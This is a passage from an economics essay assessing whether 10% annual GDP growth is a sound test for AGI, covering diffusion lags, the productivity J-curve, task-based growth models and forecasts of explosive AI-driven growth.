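The best argument for a growth test is that companies would find it hard to game. An AI company can choose which tests to publish, train its models on similar questions or leave out a test on which a model did badly, but it does not compile the developed world's GDP figures. Companies' accounting can distort a small country's figures, as it has in Ireland, but moving assets between developed countries has little effect on their combined GDP. Spending on AI is harder to exclude, because new data centers count toward GDP before anyone benefits from what they produce. Nadella seems to have had this in mind when he told Patel that the growth "can't just be supply-side."

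A growth test also requires AI to be useful across the economy. TBPN Digest reports Nadella's estimate that technology makes up 4–5% of world GDP. If technology were 5% of the economy and everything else grew at 2%, technology would have to grow by about 160% in a year to bring total growth to 10%. AI companies could not keep growing that fast for long, so lasting growth of 10% would require hospitals, builders, shops and farms to produce much more as well.

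But GDP measures how much an economy produces, not who receives the income, so growth does not guarantee widespread benefit. If machines did all the work and a few thousand people owned them, the economy could still grow at 10% and pass the test. Nadella recognized this danger in his first interview with Patel, where he argued that a stable democracy cannot have a return on capital and none on labor, but his benchmark does not require both.

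Microsoft had a financial interest in a demanding test for AGI. When Nadella made his two statements in early 2025, OpenAI could still end some of Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring AGI. A standard of 10% growth would have delayed that declaration for years, perhaps decades. His complaint about companies "self-claiming" an AGI milestone applied most obviously to OpenAI.

This is a good reason not to accept the 10% figure on Nadella's authority. It does not refute the argument, because the truth of the four premises does not depend on who states them. The contract is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Nadella was still using the benchmark in June 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had removed the main consequences of the AGI clause in April.

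He has other commercial reasons to favor it. Microsoft sells software and computing power to companies in every industry, and he told the Hard Fork audience that an economy driven by AI "can't be about one model" or three firms. A test that rewards wide use suits that business better than a test of whose model is most capable.

Nadella thinks today's AI models can already do much everyday office work. In an essay of December 6, 2026, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Satya Nadella says AI is already capable enough for much office work*, he advised companies to ask how much intelligence each task is worth before choosing a model. If he is right about what these models can do, AI can be very capable while economic growth stays ordinary. This does not contradict his argument about GDP growth, because he does not claim that these models are AGI. But it means that, even by his own account,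 slow growth is poor evidence that AI cannot do the work.

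## Whether AGI would be adopted quickly

The growth argument's first premise is that people would adopt AGI widely and soon. Hardly anyone doubts that they would adopt it eventually, so the dispute is about the diffusion lag, the delay between when a technology becomes usable and when people use it widely and effectively. The longer the lag, the less evidence today's growth figures provide about recent AI systems.

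### Computers and electric motors

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a remark now known as the Solow paradox. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, writes that US productivity growth picked up only after another decade of spending on computers. He expects a shorter lag for AI, five to eight years instead of the 15 he counts for computers. But his company sells AI to businesses, and he bases the estimate partly on what he sees among its customers.

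The economic historian Paul David found a precedent in the electric motor. Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order.

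American factories probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, owners replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the electric motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft.

The largest gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. A factory could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

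Electrifying factories took decades. In 1900 steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for factory machinery. Electric motors supplied just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Devine's figures imply that manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.4%, 1.3% and 1.1% a year in the three decades up to 1919, and then by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. The surge began about 36 years after the first factory motor, when electricity already supplied half of the power. Electricity's share of factory power in 1919 was thus a poor measure of how much it had raised output by then.

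David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam-powered plant would have lost money by tearing it down. The switch to electric power sped up after about 1914, when electricity became much cheaper, and high investment in the 1920s paid for new plants. Productivity growth rose in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries.

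Besides electricity, David and Wright cite the end of mass immigration from Europe as a cause. Hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, then rose to 50–70% above their level of a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to organize work carefully and keep experienced staff.

Slow adoption also doesn't explain the whole delay, because the first motors were too weak. Before 1885 most of them had less than one horsepower. Steam engines were inadequate at first too. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, but farmers were still plowing with horses 200 years later, because for most of that time they couldn't buy a good steam tractor. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, an essay from October 2024, explains that early engines could pump water but not turn a wheel smoothly, that they burned too much fuel, and that steam engines never became light enough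 for most farms.

The long adoption lags of past technologies are weaker evidence that AGI would be adopted slowly than they appear. A lag measured from the first crude version of a technology includes the years engineers spent making it useful. For AGI, the relevant lag starts later, when a system meets the definition.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how a useful technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. A firm that adopts the technology also has to redesign its procedures and retrain its staff. Spending on reorganization, training and software is intangible investment, which statistics often do not count as investment. The statistics include the hours spent on this work but omit much of what those hours produce.

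Suppose a firm's employees work 100 hours a week and make $10,000 of goods. For a year, they spend 10 of those hours each week reorganizing the firm around an AI system. Assume this work is worth as much as the goods they would otherwise have made. When they finish, they spend all 100 hours making goods again and produce 10% more per hour than before.

| | Before | During the reorganization | After |
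|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Hours spent reorganizing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods, counted in the statistics | $10,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |
| Value of the reorganization, not counted | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Measured output per hour | $100 | $90 | $110 |
| Output per hour with the reorganization included | $100 | $100 | $110 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%, although the employees are producing as much value as before. It then rises by 22%, overstating the real improvement of 10%. On a graph, the fall and later rise form a J.

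Total factor productivity overstates the later gain for a second reason. The firm's new procedures are a form of capital that took a year of work to create, so part of the extra $1,000 a week is a return on that investment. When statistics omit that investment, the whole gain shows up as total factor productivity.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to computers in the United States. After adjusting for intangible investment related to hardware and software, they found that total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. There is some evidence of the same pattern for AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which most early industrial users of AI had disruptions at first but later improved. It places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J, because companies have the tools but have not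 yet developed good ways to specify and check the work.

The J-curve could hide a modest gain for years, but it could not hide growth of 10% for long. If true growth were 10% and measured growth 2%, uncounted investment would have to take up an extra 7% of total output after one year, 14% after two and 31% after five. By the fifth year, nearly a third of the country's work would be going into reorganization, and people would notice that without statistics. The J-curve therefore explains why firms need time to benefit from AI better than it explains how a boom could already be under way unseen.

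### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread at about the pace of earlier technologies. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares it with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy enormously but over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes their further argument that progress in AI itself depends on adoption. Developers learn what their systems do badly when people use them for real work, so each round of improvement has to wait until the previous one is widely used.

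Second Thoughts also gives a possible reply. Developers can improve some of an AI's skills, such as programming, without leaving the laboratory, and an AI that became superhuman at programming might acquire general skills that helped it learn everything else quickly.

If, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AI can become fully capable only through wide use, it will already be in wide use when it becomes AGI. Most of the delay in adoption would then come before AGI, and growth should rise before AGI arrives or soon afterward. Their view is therefore a good reason to expect AGI to arrive late, but a weaker reason to think it could exist for decades without affecting growth.

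In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) is optimistic about what AI will be able to do but expects slow adoption. He points out that inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidized by governments, make up a large part of the economy and will be slow to use AI well. He told someone who worked in AI that sitting in on a university faculty senate meeting would convince them that adoption will be slow. Cowen adds that some employees hate AI and that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expect. He thinks AI will spread faster than electricity, which by his account arguably took up to 40 years.

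Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He had not changed his mind by June 2026. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) quotes a talk description from that month in which growth rises from about 2% to about 2.5%.

Some of his reasons don't concern adoption. In one example, AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, but regulators approve new drugs no faster than before. Even if every drug company used AI fully, the number of new drugs would hardly rise. This is an objection to the second premise, that wide use would raise growth to 10%. Cowen told *The Economist* that better AI would make such limits matter more, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025). Firms may well adopt better AI faster, but it would not remove a limit of this kind.

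### Nadella's reasons to expect a delay

Nadella gave a reason to expect slow adoption in the February 2025 interview in which he proposed growth as a benchmark. When Patel asked how fast companies would deploy AI that could work remotely, Nadella predicted "a real challenge" because companies would have to change how they work. He recalled how a multinational company made forecasts before it had personal computers. Faxes went around, somebody compiled them into a memo, people wrote in their numbers, and the forecast was ready perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Email and spreadsheets made this much faster, but only because people abandoned the old procedure and began editing a shared file.

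Nadella also compared AI to Lean, a method manufacturers use to remove waste from production step by step. Lean requires long, detailed work by managers and staff, and he expects AI to require the same in sales, finance and supply chains.

His other reason was legal. The law is based on people owning property, having rights and bearing liability, and he said that adapting it to AI was perhaps the biggest limit on the technology's power. He argued that no company can deploy a powerful AI system unless some human accepts responsibility for what it does, because no society will accept the excuse that "AI did that." Patel suggested that some country might have more permissive laws. Nadella replied that societies everywhere would care about the harm, even if some criminals and rogue states did not.

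Both reasons are plausible, but they weaken growth as a test of capability. Suppose that in January 2027 a company releases an AI system that can do every office job. Firms need eight years to change their procedures, while courts work out who is liable for the system's mistakes. Growth stays near 2% until 2035. Until then, Nadella's test would understate what the system can do, for the reasons he gave Patel.

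Legal delays also make the test depend on where people use the system. If one country settled its liability rules in a year and another took ten, the same AI would pass the growth test much earlier in the first.

The delays he expects are compatible with using growth to judge whether AI has succeeded, but hard to reconcile with his later "formula" for when AGI has arrived.

### How widely people use AI

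By late 2026 many American workplaces used AI, but few employees used it every day. In December Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cited Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, used AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped rising.

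These figures fit both sides of the dispute. AI reached a quarter of businesses within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is fast compared with electric motors. One would expect the gap between occasional and daily use if firms were still reorganizing, but also if AI could do only part of most jobs.

Organizations with few barriers to adoption can help separate the two explanations. Epoch AI is one, because its staff study AI and tried to hand over their own tasks to it. No model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task tested, and slow managers, hostile staff and old procedures cannot explain that result.

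### The immigrant analogy

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks electric motors are the wrong comparison for AGI. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he defines AGI as a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can independently do what ambitious adults do, such as found and run a company, carry out research and learn new skills. He accepts that no such system existed when he wrote, in August 2025.

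Byrnes compares AGI to skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants, who he says join an economy "immediately." They look for work that needs doing, learn what they don't know and adapt to their employer, so nobody has to rebuild factories or redesign offices before they arrive. AGI as Byrnes defines it could do the same, so he sees no reason for its adoption to take decades.

A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* had made a version of the comparison. If AI resembles a new technology, the commenter wrote, one should expect it to take decades to integrate, but if it resembles an educated and enterprising immigrant, it could take years, months or even weeks.

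Another commenter attributed the difference to whether a technology helps workers or replaces them. Artists may spend decades learning to use new illustration software well, but a client can replace an artist with an image generator in minutes. The commenter had done this himself. He had been asking artists about decorative initial letters for his website, which might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months, but he stopped the night image generators became good enough.

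In December 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Nadella, turned the analogy into an argument about existing AI. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls it "cope" to say that AI has created little value outside programming because technology takes time to spread. In his view, the models lack the abilities they would need. If they were really like human workers on a server, he argues, companies would find them easier to take on than people:

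- A new AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and could learn whatever the company's other AI workers had learned.
- Employers cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. Once they had found a good AI worker, they could make another copy of it.
- Companies already hire people all the time, so they would not need a new process to take on workers.

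According to Patel, the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way and her job includes many other small tasks that are just as particular. Training a model separately for each one would cost more than it saved. A human employee learns all of them from a few corrections and some experience.

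As further evidence, Patel points out that AI companies pay other firms to build practice environments where models learn to browse the web or do financial modeling in Excel. A person who can learn on the job does not need to rehearse every program in advance. Patel argues that much of this training would be pointless if AI companies expected their models to learn this way soon. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

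Patel also argues that because knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, companies would be willing to spend trillions on AI that could replace them. He estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue is about 10,000 times lower than those wages.

The revenue argument is weaker than it looks. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, a 10,000th of that is $3 billion, but Microsoft alone reported AI revenue of $13 billion a year by early 2025. AI revenue was therefore probably closer to a 1,000th of those wages. More importantly, revenue depends on price. If competition pushed the price of an AI worker down to 1% of the wage it replaced, AI companies could replace every knowledge worker and take in only $300 billion. So when AI labor is very cheap, low revenue doesn't show that AI has replaced little human labor.

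The growth argument depends on firms adopting AGI quickly. Nadella expects them to adopt even very capable AI slowly, so he has little basis for concluding from ordinary growth that such AI does not exist. Patel expects fast adoption, so he can draw that conclusion, and he does so for AGI as he defines it, a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

### Testing the analogy

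The comparison exaggerates how quickly skilled immigrants join an economy. IZA World of Labor's *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance* finds that they do better in the labor market than other immigrants but still face "serious challenges." Another commenter on the 2024 essay objected that only a very exceptional immigrant starts running an important desk at a bank within weeks. But these delays are much shorter than those for electric motors. If AGI took five years to be adopted, as long as an immigrant engineer might need to find suitable work, the first premise would still hold, with "soon" meaning five years.

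Part of an immigrant's difficulty is earning employers' trust. The Institute for Immigration Research's *Steps to Success* describes a survey of more than 4,000 college-educated immigrants in the United States, in which those with larger social networks were much more likely to succeed. The correlation does not prove that contacts cause success, since successful people also meet more people, but employers clearly care about recommendations. An AI worker would have some advantages in earning trust, because a company could test it for months, as in Mann's economic Turing test, and then trust a thousand identical copies. It would also come from a supplier the company already knew.

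Identical copies would also make identical mistakes. If an AI accountant misunderstood a tax rule, every client could have the same problem on the same day, whereas an immigrant accountant's mistake would affect only one employer. Careful companies would therefore need more evidence before relying on the AI than before hiring one person, although they would need it only once.

Licensing slows immigrants too. A foreign doctor may have to pass new exams and repeat years of training before treating patients. But the foreign doctor can follow an established procedure, while an AI doctor would usually need a change in the law. A licensed human could instead approve the AI's work and accept the liability, as Nadella expects. This speeds up adoption but limits the gain, because the human still has to check every result. Licensing also cannot explain slow adoption in the many office jobs that require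 no license.

Unlike an immigrant, an AI worker needs computer chips and electricity to run, which could delay adoption. Patel suggested to Nadella that computing power would be the main bottleneck if AI were to raise world growth to 10%, and Nadella agreed. The length of the delay would depend on how much computing power each AI worker needed. Suppose factories make 10 million suitable chips a year, and one chip can run one AI worker at human speed for all 168 hours of the week. Each chip would then do the work of about four full-time employees. Filling the roughly 60 million US jobs that people can do from home would take about a year and a half of chip production, or about 14 years if each AI worker needed ten chips.

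Byrnes does not expect such shortages to last. He argues that AGI would help design around scarce parts, and that human brains prove intelligence can run on sugar, water and oxygen. A commenter replied that redesigning chips and power supplies takes many steps in sequence, so the slowest would limit the speed of the whole process. Either way, a chip shortage would be easy to notice, because employers would bid up the price of the available AI workers until it came close to human wages, and AI companies' revenue would rise sharply. A shortage could therefore explain slow growth only if spending on AI were high.

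Private knowledge is the hardest test for current systems. An AI worker could read a company's files far faster than a new employee, once it had access, though a cautious security department might take months to grant it. But companies never write down much of what their staff know, such as which customer always pays late or how the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides. New employees learn this by asking and by making mistakes. An AI that could do the same would face only a short delay, but if it couldn't, the company would have to write everything down first, which is a large reorganization. From outside, this would look like slow adoption by the company, even though the cause would be the AI's inability to learn the way new employees do.

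The analogy understates AGI most in how quickly it could be copied. A country that wants another million engineers has to train them or attract them from abroad. Once one AI engineer works well, a company with enough chips could run a million copies. Each copy could also pass on what it learned, although Patel expects the benefits to shrink as the number of copies grows. Some of that knowledge would be confidential, and a law firm would not want its AI worker to share it with a rival's.

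The analogy also leaves out scale. A company can hire one immigrant without changing anything, but to replace 900 of its 1,000 employees with AI, it would have to decide who supervises the AI, who answers to customers and what the remaining 100 people do. Existing companies might take years to do this. New ones could organize themselves around AI from the start, much as the fully electrified factories of the 1920s avoided the old shafts. If AGI can found companies, as Byrnes's definition requires, customers could benefit without waiting for established firms to change.

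### Which definitions allow a long lag

The lag depends on how much of the work of adoption AGI can do itself, which varies by definition. Users of a system that excels at separate tasks still have to redesign jobs around it, find the relevant information and check the results. They would have much less to do if the system could learn and do a whole job.

| Definition of AGI | What would still delay adoption | Is a lag of decades plausible? |
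|---|---|---|
| Charter definition, judged by the quality of separate tasks | Cost, redesigning jobs, supplying context, checking, law, computing supply | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | A price of up to five times human labor, the tasks it cannot do, law, computing supply | Yes, if the price falls slowly |
| Drop-in remote worker | Trust, law, computing supply | Not for most remote jobs |
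| Economic Turing test | Law, computing supply, reorganizing for large numbers of AI workers | Not for the jobs in which it passes |
| High-level machine intelligence, in the surveys | Law, public resistance, building enough machines | Only if governments or the public block it |

On this reading, the Charter definition could apply to a system that is as hard to put to use as electric motors were in factories built around drive shafts. Slow growth would then be weak evidence that no such system existed. But the definition also allows a system that learns every job by itself, which would spread quickly, so a long lag is possible but not certain.

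By definition, a drop-in remote worker would not require firms to spend decades reorganizing. The remaining delays might add up to several years, especially in law and medicine, but they give little reason to expect a 40-year delay for most remote work. The machines described in the surveys should also spread quickly once people can build enough of them, because they can also do the work of reorganizing a firm.

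The first premise is therefore strong for the more demanding definitions and weak for the Charter's. Only about one in six US employees used AI daily in late 2026. This is good evidence that the models companies had been using for a year or more were not drop-in remote workers. It is much weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra, because even a skilled immigrant who arrived in September might still have been looking for a job in December.

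## Whether wide use would raise growth to 10%

Even if firms adopted AGI quickly, the growth argument would still need its second premise, that wide use would raise growth to about 10% a year. American history offers little support for this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) shows that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all came into wide use in that time, and none raised the long-run rate. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same.

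But none of those inventions could do most of the work that people do, so the historical record does not settle how AGI would affect growth. Growth theory can at least show what that effect would depend on.

### Tasks and weak links

Economists who study automation often use a task model, which treats total output as the result of many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Automation means that machines take over a task from people. How much this raises total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When the elasticity is above one, plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another, as free coffee might for a shortage of tea. When it is below one, the scarce tasks, which economists call weak links, limit output, just as a bicycle maker who cannot get more frames gains little from free wheels.

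The calculation is simplest at an elasticity of one half, because output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task:

output = 1 / (a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + …)

Each *x* is the amount of one task, each *a* is that task's weight, and the weights add up to one. If any *x* is small, its fraction is large and output is low.

If an economy only builds houses, it might have 50 designers and 50 builders. Each worker supplies one unit of a task, and both tasks have a weight of one half, so output is 1 / (0.5/50 + 0.5/50), or 50 houses a year. If AI then makes designs free and unlimited, the first fraction falls to zero and output rises to 1 / (0.5/50), or 100 houses. Better plans save the builders some time, but with only 50 builders, more designs can't raise output above 100. If the 50 designers become equally good builders, output reaches 1 / (0.5/100), or 200 houses.

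The same reasoning applies to any share *s* of tasks that becomes free. If the workers who did those tasks don't move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). If they do move, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much labor, so output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*)². The table shows these gains spread over 20 years and over seven.

| Share of tasks made free | Where the freed workers go | Output is multiplied by at most | Added growth per year, over 20 years | Added growth per year, over 7 years |
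|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Nowhere | 1.3 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 25% | To the remaining tasks | 1.8 | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| 50% | Nowhere | 2 | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| 50% | To the remaining tasks | 4 | 7.2% | 21.9% |
| 75% | Nowhere | 4 | 7.2% | 21.9% |
| 75% | To the remaining tasks | 16 | 14.9% | 48.6% |

An economy that already grows at 2% a year needs about eight more percentage points to reach Nadella's 10%. Automating half of all tasks in seven years would be enough even if no displaced workers found new jobs, but automating them over 20 years would fall slightly short even if all of them did.

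The gains also end once the economy makes full use of the free tasks, and growth then returns to its old rate unless machines take over more tasks. Slow adoption therefore weakens the growth argument, because it both delays the surge in growth and lowers its peak. A fourfold rise in output spread over 40 years adds only 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which never gets near 10%.

### How much the elasticity matters

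One half is a convenient value for the elasticity, and it may be too high. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the case in which labor stays put. With *σ* for the elasticity, output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *s* is now the share of the economy's costs that goes to the free tasks. The next table applies the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy, and to all cognitive labor. Jones and Tonetti count cognitive labor as a third of the economy, on the assumption that it earns half of all wages.

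| Tasks made free and unlimited | *σ* = 0.2 | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive labor, as a third of the economy | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Cognitive labor, as half of the economy | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

At an elasticity of one or more, the gain has no upper limit.

The elasticity the economists use has changed considerably. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and found that free cognitive labor would raise GDP by 50%. In March they used 0.3, which cut the gain from 50% to less than 20%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article that summer, reports an illustration in which cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs and replacing it raises GDP by 19%.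 That figure matches an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same change would have doubled GDP.

There is decent evidence that the elasticity is below one. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite a review that found a mean estimate of 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labor. They treat this as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, because some of the substitution between capital and labor comes from machines taking over new tasks.

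This evidence concerns machines that could do some tasks well and others not at all. It shows that more computing is a poor substitute for a nurse, but it has little bearing on a machine that can do the nurse's job, since that machine would remove a weak link. So the elasticity matters most for definitions of AGI that leave much of the work to people.

### What automation did for past growth

Jones and Tonetti applied the task model to US business since 1950. They used a ChatGPT research tool to list tasks that each industry had always needed, such as tilling soil or fitting windshields, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in every decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

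Automating a task does not raise productivity immediately, because firms switch as soon as the machine costs the same as the worker. Productivity rises later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

They then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but firms had never used them for new tasks. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of the work, while the other two thirds limited output.

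The result supports one part of the growth argument because it implies that automation was the main source of past growth. But it depends heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If firms had automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the machines' advantage over people in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and automation would explain much less of past growth.

### The simulated future

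In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, automation leads to more automation. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and machines take over more tasks, including some in research. In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are only 13% richer than if growth had not accelerated.

In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Jones presented newer figures in May 2026 that put growth at 13% in 2040. The dates are not very reliable, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, which was not true of the real economy. The simulation is more informative about how long the rise takes. Even with very fast automation, the economy needs about two decades to reach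 Nadella's benchmark.

After that, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. But if people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth speeds up for decades and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. Growth would then be slower than it is today, so anyone who applied the growth test would conclude that AGI had not arrived, even though machines did 97% of the tasks.

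### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a much-cited low estimate in 2024. AI, he calculated, would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity over the following decade. His method was to multiply the share of tasks that AI would change by the average saving on each. Earlier research suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that using it would pay within ten years for about 23% of those. Experiments with early AI tools implied that it would cut the total cost of these tasks by about 15%. The gain over the decade is then

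0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

Acemoglu lowered this somewhat because the experiments tested tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn. Jones and Tonetti mention a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure.

Multiplying shares by savings works well for small changes, when the elasticity hardly matters, but is unreliable for large ones. If half of all tasks became free, the rule would give a gain of 50%, while the task model gives 19% to 100% as the elasticity rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even if no workers move to other tasks.

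The larger problem with using Acemoglu's figure against the growth argument is that it does not concern AGI. It is based on what chatbots could do in about 2023 and how many firms would find them worth buying. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about low estimates in general, which consider only recent models such as GPT-4. Even if Acemoglu is right about those tools, AGI could still bring growth of 10%.

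### The case for explosive growth

In standard growth models, doubling both the machines and the workers doubles output. Investors can pay for more machines but not for more people, so machines pile up, each new one adds less than the last, and growth settles down. AI that could do all human work would remove this brake, because part of each year's output could buy more AI workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, describe this as capital that can "self-replicate." Growth would then be roughly

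growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

For the present economy, Jones and Tonetti put investment at 20% of output, annual output at 40 cents per dollar of capital, and depreciation at 5% a year. With these figures, annual growth is 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3%.

So replacing all labor gives 10% growth only if the machines are also productive enough. If each dollar spent on chips, robots and buildings yielded 75 cents a year, growth would be 0.20 × 0.75 − 0.05, or 10%. Starting from 40 cents, reaching that yield would take about 16 years if machines improved as fast as they have across US business, and less than seven if they improved as fast as computers. Saving more would also bring 10% growth sooner. At 40 cents per dollar, the economy would grow at 10% if people invested 37.5% of output, which is less than China has invested in many recent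 years.

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, identifies three sources of very fast growth. Investment can enlarge an AI workforce without limit, that workforce can grow far faster than a human population, and a burst of automation alone can raise output greatly in a short time, as in the seven-year column of the first table. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judge that most would probably not prevent such growth. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but think high confidence is unwarranted.

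The second feedback loop comes from research. A larger AI workforce includes more AIs doing research, and their discoveries make every machine more productive. Trammell and Korinek describe such capital as able to "self-improve," and conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably both self-replicate and self-improve.

What works against this is that ideas get harder to find. In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, research effort eventually has to rise eightfold for each doubling of the stock of ideas. They summarize the contest in one number, *Φ*, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Above one, the feedback wins and growth keeps accelerating. Below one, growth settles at *Φn*/(1 − *Φ*), where *n* is population growth. Their computer-industry simulation has a *Φ* of about 2. The simulation based on past patterns has 0.95, and with population growth of 1% a year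 its long-run growth rate is

0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19%

Even in the pessimistic simulation, growth ends up well above Nadella's benchmark if every task is eventually automated, but only after more than a century. The 19% is also sensitive to *Φ*, and would fall to 9% if *Φ* were 0.90 and to 4% if it were 0.80.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study the same contest and find much faster growth. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Within six years the economy reaches a singularity, the date at which output in the model becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means that growth would become extremely fast until it met some limit the model leaves out.

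The two simulations differ in where automation starts. Jones and Tonetti use a single process for goods and research, so research can be fully automated only when everything else is. Davidson and colleagues automate software research first, and its improvements then spread. They also find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome if machines take over tasks fast enough.

### What separates the forecasts

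Commentators disagree about why the forecasts are so far apart. O'Neill and colleagues think it is largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap mainly to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. Both explanations are partly right. Acemoglu's estimate is low because it assumes AI with limited capabilities, and the estimates by Jones and Tonetti are low because the tasks AI does not do limit growth.

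The disagreement about weak links is partly about robots. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that followed a talk by Jones, accepts the task model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, and predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

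That reply is strong if the robots arrive, but 2030 is a bold date, and the post gives little evidence for it beyond AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks and a few results in robot dexterity. In the task model, a delay would hold back output. With an elasticity of one half, AI that did half of all tasks would at most double output if nobody changed jobs, however good it became at those tasks.

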